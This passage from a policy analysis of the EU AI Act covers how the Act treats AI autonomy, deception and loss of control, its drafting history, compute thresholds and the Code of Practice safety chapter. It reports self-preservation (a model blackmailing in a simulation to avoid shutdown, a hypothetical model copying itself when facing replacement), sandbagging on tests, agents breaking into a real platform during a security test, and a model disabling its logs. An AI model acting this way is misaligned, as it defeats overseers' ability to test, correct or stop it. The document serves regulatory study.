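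These findings suggest that a good test result is weaker evidence for a capable model than for a household appliance, though they don't show that any high-risk product has passed a conformity assessment through deception. Providers can make tests more realistic, study a model's internal workings and monitor its behaviour after sale. Article 9 already requires them to consider data from real use. But a model that detects this monitoring may behave well during it too.

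### The stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This rule works well for a robot arm in a factory, because workers can press a button on the wall and the arm is harmless once it stops moving.

Each part of this is less certain for the power company's agent. Someone must notice that it needs stopping, which may take hours if one bad decision is recorded among thousands of routine log entries. The stop command must reach every copy of the agent, including any it has started on other computers. If the agent manages access rights, it may also control the account an engineer would use to shut it down. Stopping it may also be unsafe, because an agent halted halfway through switching power from one line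 to another could leave a town without electricity.

All of these problems can arise by accident. Loss of control in the fuller sense also involves an agent that works against being stopped. An agent that has a goal and can plan may work out that it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off, as Claude did in the blackmail experiment. This does not require hatred or consciousness. To resist, the agent also needs enough skill and access. The blackmail took place in a simulation, but in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a real AI platform.

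According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, some experts find scenarios in which nobody can regain control of an AI system implausible, while others think they are likely enough, given their severity, to deserve attention now. The Commission's expert group had the same disagreement in 2019. The need for a working stop button doesn't depend on who is right, because a power company needs one whether its AI agent is scheming or has a bug.

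Smith proposes as a practical rule that oversight should be an external constraint on an agent rather than an instruction inside it. For example, an agent could be denied the password it needs to delete things, rather than told to ask first. Article 14 could be read as requiring such a constraint or as accepting an instruction. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a strict authority could conclude that an instruction the agent might ignore does not meet that standard, or even that a system nobody can reliably stop may not go on sale. But the article requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible", and the overseer's powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could contest that strict reading.

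### Could the existing rules stretch?

Defenders of the Act can fairly point out that its wording is broad. After the published experiments, a provider of a high-risk agent could hardly call deception unforeseeable. Under a recital in the Act's introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should consider how a system interacts with its environment and with other AI systems. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to apply measures that reflect the state of the art, so providers should have to do more as testing methods improve. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies that arise from interacting with people or other systems.

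This is a good answer for systems that are already high-risk, but it does not apply to the shoe shop's agent. Broad wording also cannot provide a reliable test where researchers do not yet have one.

The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III helps with some of the most serious cases, such as the power company's agent, but the Commission reads it narrowly. For example, it would not classify AI that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid under a worker's supervision as high-risk. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and the electricity supply, but reasons that the link to the harm is indirect. Agents often cause harm indirectly, through a long series of steps that each look harmless.

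A more basic reply is that the law should regulate uses, because harm arises in use. Many people who work on AI policy hold this view. The same language model can write birthday poems or decide who gets a loan, and it would be silly to impose the same checks on both. Rules based on a model's capabilities also go out of date quickly, whereas wrongly refusing someone a loan will still be harmful in 20 years.

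This reply works better against the problem of autonomy than it first appears. The damage the shop's agent can do depends on what the shop gives it access to, which is part of how the agent is used. Lawmakers could therefore treat "making irreversible changes to important computer systems without approval" as a high-risk use. The Commission can already add uses to Annex III without a new law, if they belong to one of the eight areas and are at least as risky as those on the list. Under Article 7, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. On those terms, it seems the Commission could add an entry for agents in critical digital infrastructure, but not one for agents in shoe shops.

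The reply is much weaker against deception. If a model can detect when it is being tested, its test results are unreliable evidence for every use, so listing more uses would not help. Loss of control is an intermediate case. Limits on an agent's access are part of how it is used, but an agent that gets around them ends up in a use that nobody chose. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* (Warthon, 2026) found that neither EU nor US law offers a complete framework for the risks of agents that call outside tools as they work.

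The table sets the three risks against the assumptions in the high-risk rules.

| Assumption | Autonomy | Deception | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a known purpose (Articles 3 and 6) | The agent may choose methods that amount to a new use | The description may be honest and the behaviour may differ from it | The agent pursues its goal in ways that no company chose |
| The provider can list the harms in advance (Article 9) | There are too many possible sequences of steps to list | The provider can foresee the risk but may fail to detect it | The provider can foresee the outline, but experts disagree about the likelihood |
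| The harm has a victim or damages something (Articles 3, 9 and 27) | Usually holds once something goes wrong | Fails while the deception has not yet caused harm | Early warning signs may harm nobody |
| A person decides and can intervene (Article 14) | The agent may act too fast, or irreversibly | The overseer relies on false information | The agent may evade or resist the stop command |
| Tests predict behaviour in use (Articles 9 and 15) | New tools and settings change the behaviour | Fails if the model recognises the test | A realistic test could itself be dangerous |

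## How were general-purpose models added to the law?

In June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write essays, answer questions and produce computer code. Because GPT-3 had no particular purpose, the Commission's proposal did not clearly cover it until another company turned it into, say, a tool for screening job applicants. That company would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

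*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the gap to the way policymakers pictured AI in the late 2010s. The scandals of those years involved statistical software, such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending, and the tools Cambridge Analytica used to profile voters. It makes sense to ask what such software is for and whether its data are biased. The proposal defined AI as software that works towards "human-defined objectives", although the Commission had written in 2018 of systems that act "with some degree of autonomy". The Council put autonomy back into the definition in December 2022. Six months later the Parliament accepted that a system's objectives might be "explicit or implicit", so the definition no longer required people to set them.

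### From exemption to high-risk duties

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, addressed the problem first. Its presidency, which rotates among the governments every six months, drafts the compromises. Slovenia, then holding the presidency, added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). According to a recital, these systems had no intended purpose, so supplying one would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who used one for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk system, would become the provider and take on the duties. The original developer was only expected to cooperate "as appropriate".

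This approach was clear, but it placed the fewest duties on the companies that best understood the technology. France held the presidency next and reversed it. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), from May, deleted Article 52a and applied much of the high-risk regime to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. The developer would have to manage risks, check its training data, write documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. It would assess its own compliance. The French text left out human oversight and logging, presumably because these depend on the finished product. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies.

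Because general-purpose models had no specific intended purpose, the French drafters read "intended purpose" as "possible use". Taken literally, this would have required the developer of a language model to manage the risks of every high-risk use the model could serve, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. But the developer could have avoided this duty by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. This could have rewarded developers for not studying how people misused their models, since those who did would find such reasons and lose the exemption.

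The Czech government, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2022, put off the hardest part, which was deciding how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The European Commission would decide this later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it can adopt without a new law. The think tank Open Future noted in *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* that these provisions had not changed between late September and the Council's final position in December.

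### Lobbying before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommended changes to the definition and to each of the French articles, arguing that the law had to be ready for rapid progress.

The French text defined a general-purpose system by what its provider intended it to do and gave speech recognition and translation as examples, so a simple dictation program might have qualified. Mozilla (2022) contrasted this with a definition from researchers at the Future of Life Institute and University College London, which covered systems that can do a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not specifically trained to do. The adopted Act also defines general-purpose models by what they can do, but it does not mention tasks they were not trained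 to do.

Industry mostly wanted these systems left out. According to Time magazine, OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The lobby group Allied for Startups warned in *AI Act & startups* that extensive duties on the original developers would raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. But many start-ups build on someone else's model and would benefit if its developer had to test it properly.

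In a statement dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

### Parliament writes rules for foundation models

The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading its work on the Act, told Reuters in early 2023 that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in any depth, according to *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024). Yet in February he and the other lead member, Brando Benifei, reportedly suggested putting systems such as ChatGPT on the high-risk list. Opponents replied that a program that only generates text was "not risky at all".

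Outside Parliament, people worried about discrimination and people worried about loss of control were making similar demands. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April the AI Now Institute, a New York research body critical of large technology companies, published a brief with dozens of co-signatories urging the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI from the Act.

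Parliament wrote separate duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. It did not put ChatGPT on the high-risk list. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the vote on this text as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, on 14 June 2023.

Under the new Article 28b, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before releasing a model. It would have to do this throughout development, using methods such as consulting independent experts, and document any risks it could not remove. It would also have to examine its data for bias, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would need safeguards against illegal content and would have to publish a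 summary of the copyrighted material used in training. All these requirements would also apply to open-source models.

The European Parliament also required appropriate levels of "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, so this requirement comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Council's drafts. But Parliament did not define "corrigibility" in the article, and may only have meant that developers should be able to fix faults. In a recital, it acknowledged that expertise in assessing whether such models met the requirements was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed.

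### Three governments object

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. In the autumn, Spain, which now held the Council presidency, proposed tiered rules that were stricter for "high-impact" models.

In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do, where it fails and how they tested it. They would face no penalties at first. The three countries objected, in Wolff and colleagues' summary, that rules for the models themselves would be inconsistent with an Act based on the risks of particular uses. BusinessEurope had made the same argument a year earlier.

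France seemed to have changed its mind since 2022, although a country that holds the presidency drafts on behalf of all the governments and may not agree with the text. By then it also had a leading AI company, Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 with advice from Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister when the French presidency wrote its draft. Germany had Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. News reports linked both companies to their governments' resistance, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate applications rather than the models underneath them. It is hard to know how much the companies influenced their governments, because both governments already feared that Europe was falling behind the United States.

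### The December deal

The Spanish presidency tried to satisfy both sides. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, it described its proposed duties as "very limited". All developers would evaluate and document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and respect copyright. A model would reach the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Its developer would then also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Developers could show compliance through a code of practice. This was similar to the codes the three governments had asked for, but it would be backed by legal duties. A new AI Office would supervise the models.

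The compromise defined models with systemic risk partly by their unpredictability, because their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers build and release them. The adopted definitions omit this point. Unlike the compromise, the adopted definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after three days of talks. They kept the two tiers but cut the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of what Spain had proposed. The number of business users became one of the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to place a model in the upper tier. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

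The drafts would have treated the same model very differently. Suppose a large American company trained a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and supplied it to 20,000 European businesses, one of which used it to build recruitment software.

| Text | What the model's developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Very little, since the recruitment firm would carry the high-risk duties |
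| Slovenian text, November 2021 | The same, now stated expressly |
| French text, May 2022 | Meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless it had excluded high-risk uses in good faith |
| Council position, December 2022 | Meet requirements that the Commission would specify later, with a similar exception |
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Meet every duty for foundation models, regardless of the model's size or number of users |
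| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Publish a model card and follow a code of conduct, at first without penalties |
| Spanish compromise, November 2023 | Meet the duties of the upper tier, because of its business users |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Meet the duties of the upper tier, because of its computing power |

Boine and Rolnick, writing during the negotiations, compared adding general-purpose AI to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because lawmakers had built the Act around how AI is used. The comparison suits the French text best, since it applied rules written for systems with a known purpose to systems without one. Parliament and the Spanish presidency largely avoided the problem by writing separate rules for models. It returns when a company builds a product on a model, because the product still has to fit the Act's original categories.

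### How much did ChatGPT change?

Many writers credit ChatGPT with bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers recognised the Act's gap on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT's release. Smuha and Yeung write in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Council took ChatGPT into account in its December 2022 position. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues more narrowly that large models such as ChatGPT led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules.

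The dates count against the first two accounts. Smuha and Yeung themselves date the Council's text to 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. Its provisions on general-purpose AI were two months older, and Slovenia had raised the subject a year earlier. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* already described the issue as "hotly debated" when its examples were GPT-3 and image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion.

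CERRE's account is more convincing. Before ChatGPT, governments were debating how many of the high-risk obligations a developer should bear for products that others might build, and a developer could hope to avoid those obligations by ruling out high-risk uses. Afterwards, lawmakers regulated the models regardless of their use, with stricter rules for more capable ones. Tudorache's early prediction that the Act would hardly cover generative AI suggests that Parliament had not planned this from the start.

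Other events of 2023, including the release of the more capable GPT-4 in March and a series of international talks on AI safety, also increased the pressure to regulate general-purpose models, so the effect of ChatGPT cannot be isolated. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, but through rules that the Commission wrote later and tied to high-risk uses. A separate tier for the most capable models would have been much less likely.

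### Where the words on control came from

Recital 110, in the Act's non-binding introduction, lists risks that general-purpose models could pose. These risks include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

Spain's compromise of 28 November 2023 has no such passage in its part on general-purpose AI. The passage appears as Recital 60m in a draft of 21 January 2024 that the law firm Schoenherr (2024) reproduced. It therefore seems to have been added in those eight weeks, either in the final talks or in the technical drafting that followed.

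The January draft gives the recital's origin as "GSC", presumably the General Secretariat of the Council, whose civil servants support the governments' negotiations. Many other recitals, including some on copyright, have the same label, so it probably identifies the office that supplied the wording rather than the person or government that wanted it. It remains unclear who first proposed the passage.

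The recital attributes its list to "international approaches", and some of its wording appears in two earlier documents. The phrase about control matches the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The item on models that copy themselves and the warning about chain reactions that could affect an entire city match a code of conduct that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. The drafters seem to have combined the two documents.

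France, Germany and Italy had endorsed both documents only weeks before they argued for self-regulation. Governments had already accepted the passage's wording in these non-binding documents, and the Act placed it in a recital, which is also non-binding. This may explain why the passage caused so little public argument, even though the Commission's expert group had fought over similar scenarios until its last meeting in 2019. Parliament had put corrigibility in a binding article, but the adopted Act does not contain the word.

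## What must developers of the most capable models do about these risks?

Unlike Recital 110, Article 55 of the Act is binding. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for large-scale dangers and reduce them, whatever their customers use the models for.

Some lighter duties apply to every general-purpose model. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give useful information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers of free, open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary, unless the model has systemic risk.

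Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

### What makes a risk systemic?

Under Article 3, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

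If a new model writes convincing phishing emails but a dozen older models do this equally well, its developer can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. That argument fails if the new model can also find flaws in hospital software that no earlier model could find. What the definition covers therefore changes as models improve, and a risk that is systemic today may be ordinary in three years. The reference to the EU market probably reflects Article 114 of the treaty, the Act's main legal basis, more than any theory of danger.

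Besides the examples about control and self-copying, the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, and harmful bias. According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend partly on how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. In the recital, autonomy contributes to the risk whatever the model's purpose, whereas in the high-risk rules it mainly affects how much oversight a system needs once its purpose has made it high-risk.

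### Counting to 10²⁵

Nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether it will be among the most advanced, so lawmakers used training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51, consolidated in July 2026, still has this figure.

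For a typical large language model, developers can estimate the number with a short formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The factor of six arises because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

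| Model | Calculation | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The smaller model would cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example in which Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in just over three weeks.

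The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They specify which computing counts toward a model's total. If a developer has a model write 100 private practice problems and keeps the best ten for training, the computing behind all 100 counts. Computing used for failed experiments and safety tests does not count. The computing that went into a "parent" model is also excluded when a developer uses distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. This last exclusion is generous, because a small model can learn a good deal from its parent without the parent's computing being added to its total.

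A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this threshold. Training away a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so a company could usually do it and stay below the threshold. However, the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

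A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Because companies reserve their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate, before the main training run starts, whether a model will pass the threshold. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by forecasting its benchmark scores. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of complying with Article 55. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

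### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Many people think training compute is a poor measure of a model's capabilities, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its guidelines. The threshold can miss dangerous models because a developer with better data or methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations. A model may also do better on hard problems when it has longer to work on each answer, and that computing happens after training.

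The compute threshold can also catch too many harmless models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter raised this concern in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5–15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures based on capabilities, or set up a fast way for developers to contest the presumption.

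The main reply is that a developer knows roughly how much compute training will take before it begins, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test. Compute is also harder for the model to manipulate. A model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly on it, but it cannot change how much compute was used to train it.

The threshold is also only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), officials accepted that some models below the state of the art might pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

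- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used, or signs of it such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- results of benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
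- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses have access
- the number of registered end users

The European Commission notes in its answers on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can decide whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk. A smaller model that works for days without supervision could therefore qualify even if a larger chatbot did not. In principle, this is a reasonable answer to the objection that the rules miss some models, but someone has to notice such a model first, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to draw attention to it.

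Compute is a defensible first filter as long as officials correct it in both directions. If they leave the threshold unchanged while computing gets cheaper, the filter will mostly add models that are no longer near the frontier, without getting better at identifying dangerous ones.

### A protein model that may escape

Designation is also limited to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Such tools could help researchers make vaccines and medicines, but people worry that they might also help someone design a biological weapon.

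Qureshi and colleagues divided the path from intention to attack into seven steps and concluded that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that their method simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools add little to the real-world risk. The evidence that ESM3 itself is dangerous is therefore thin, but a more capable successor would raise the same legal problem.

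Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. ESM3, which produces proteins, looks rather similar to the Commission's examples of models outside the rules, such as those trained only to play chess or to model the weather.

ESM3 could still arguably count as a general-purpose model, because the Act does not specify whether "significant generality" can exist within a single field, and ESM3 performs several distinct tasks within biology. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, although that item could equally refer to a language model that handles them alongside text.

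The paper probably understates the problem for the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. It attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to this version, the smallest, which it says has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the downloadable version fails the guidelines' computing test as well as their language test. The largest version exceeds the lower computing threshold but is far below 10²⁵.

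Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3, or it could rewrite its guidelines to include models that are general within one field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that specialised models can be classed as posing systemic risk. They could also use other laws, such as export controls or the planned European Biotech Act. The paper favours designation combined with new guidelines, since the Commission can do both alone. An amendment would take longer but fit the risk better, because a model's ability to help make a weapon has little to do with whether it can also perform unrelated tasks.

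### From training to report

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

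Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model is new, its developer has signed the code, and the maker of the shoe shop's cloud agent wants to build on it. The developer must approve a written framework for managing systemic risks, and must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework must include a forecast of when the developer will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

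The developer then identifies the risks. It draws up its own list under the headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, where discrimination would belong if the developer finds it serious enough. It must always include four risks that the chapter names:

| Named risk | What the developer worries about |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model helps someone cause an attack or accident |
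| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful people |

The chapter lists deception, self-copying, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes of loss of control. These are much closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than anything in the high-risk rules. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, requiring companies to consider specific kinds of risk goes beyond their existing practice.

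For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. In one, the model might run a customer's servers, discover that an engineer plans to replace it, and copy itself elsewhere. The developer also considers what the model can do, what it can reach and how it tends to behave. The tendencies on the chapter's list are:

- acting against what people intend, or against human values
- using its abilities harmfully, for example to deceive or manipulate
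- making things up or hiding where information came from
- discriminating
- performing unreliably
- disregarding legal duties that a person in its position would have
- pursuing goals too hard, resisting changes to them or seeking power
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

The chapter's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike Article 5 of the Act, this definition clearly covers deception of the engineers who test a model.

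Next, the developer analyses each risk. It collects outside evidence such as incident records and expert opinion, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The tests must use state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. They must also reflect how people will use the model, so the developer should give it tools like those of a cloud agent instead of just asking it questions. Testers need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most risks.

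Developers must normally have independent outsiders test the model too. A developer can do without them if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed or one that was on the market before the code. This exception should reduce the burden on developers of models that pass 10²⁵ FLOP but are not near the frontier.

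The developer must now decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each named risk, it sets tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that this model has not reached. For loss of control, one tier might cover models that can run a company's servers for a week unaided, and a higher tier might cover models that can copy themselves past ordinary security. The developer must leave a safety margin because tests may miss abilities and safeguards may fail. If a risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must make it acceptable before continuing to develop, release or use the model.

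Suppose testers find that the model sometimes switches off its logs to finish a task faster. The developer could retrain it, add a monitor for its actions, or limit early access to vetted customers. The chapter also suggests defences against a model that can undermine its own safeguards. The developer then repeats the assessment, including tests of whether the new safeguards work when someone tries to break them.

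The chapter's security measures are meant to stop people from stealing the model and to stop the model from escaping. Developers must protect it at least against a team of about ten skilled hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They need to plan for hackers working for a government only if they expect such an attack. The chapter counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, and its measures against them include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other computers. A developer can skip the security commitment if a better model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

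Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if the Office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith. In the report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed and state what would change that decision. The report must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available outside reports. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

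### AI that builds AI

The chapter treats automated AI research as a possible source of systemic risk and requires developers to consider whether a model can automate such research or improve itself. The definition of loss of control also mentions models that create or improve other models on their own. The worry is that each generation could help build a more capable successor faster than people can check the results.

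Developers also have to tell the AI Office whether they use the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to use AI in developing it over the next six months. This could give officials early notice of a change that would otherwise be hard to see from outside. But automated research is not one of the four named risks, so no developer has to set a separate tier for it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had such thresholds in their own safety policies. The chapter is less specific on this point than those policies, though it requires the companies to tell a regulator more.

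### How much of the gap does this close?

The table returns to the assumptions that fit badly with autonomy, deception and loss of control.

| Assumption in the high-risk rules | What the chapter does instead | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a known purpose | Its duties cover the model whatever the use | The developer may not know what access a customer gives the model |
| The provider can list the harms in advance | Developers search for unexpected behaviour and monitor the model after release | They can still miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for |
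| The harm has a victim | Resistance to oversight is a source of risk before it hurts anyone | Developers decide how much risk is acceptable |
| A person can intervene | Developers must assess loss of control | There is no specific requirement for a working stop command |
| Tests predict behaviour in use | Developers must minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers | Researchers have no fully reliable way to do this |

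This is an improvement for the shoe shop, because the developer of its agent's model now has to examine deception and resistance to being stopped. But the agent's maker could have chosen the 70-billion-parameter model instead. Unless the Commission designated that model, its developer would not have to do any of this, even though the agent might have the same passwords and could delete the same database.

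Developers' freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable comes from the product-safety tradition, and it creates the same conflict of interest as in the case of the essay marker. Two developers could test models with the same ability to copy themselves, each follow its own framework, and reach opposite decisions about whether the risk is acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues added some discipline by requiring developers to make the tiers measurable, defend them in writing and send that defence to the AI Office without being asked. Fixing the levels in law would also be premature, since nobody knows how much autonomy is too much and a number from 2025 might already look wrong. These points justify flexibility for now, but they don't set a common minimum. Until the AI Office or a standard provides one, a determined developer can choose levels that let it proceed.

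Basing the tiers on capabilities means that developers do not have to trust a model's motives, because the tier depends on what the model could do if it behaved badly. If developers relied on a model's apparent good intentions instead, a model that behaved well only during tests could pass easily. Developers may still underestimate what a model could do if it hides its abilities.

A harder problem is that the tests are immature. The chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods, but a model that recognises tests could still defeat them, just as it could defeat a conformity assessment. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour is meant as a remedy, but it may make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The chapter gives this as an example of a limitation developers should report.

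In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepted that external evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first and said it would take this into account in enforcement. That is fair to developers who are trying to comply, but inconsistent methods also mean that the public should treat a completed evaluation as useful evidence about a model rather than proof that it is safe.

### Who signed?

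Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk in the EU. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies with no obvious need for the safety chapter, so the names are more informative than the total.

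Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Commission's AI code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of the code, complaining that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Commission's list of signatories includes none of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

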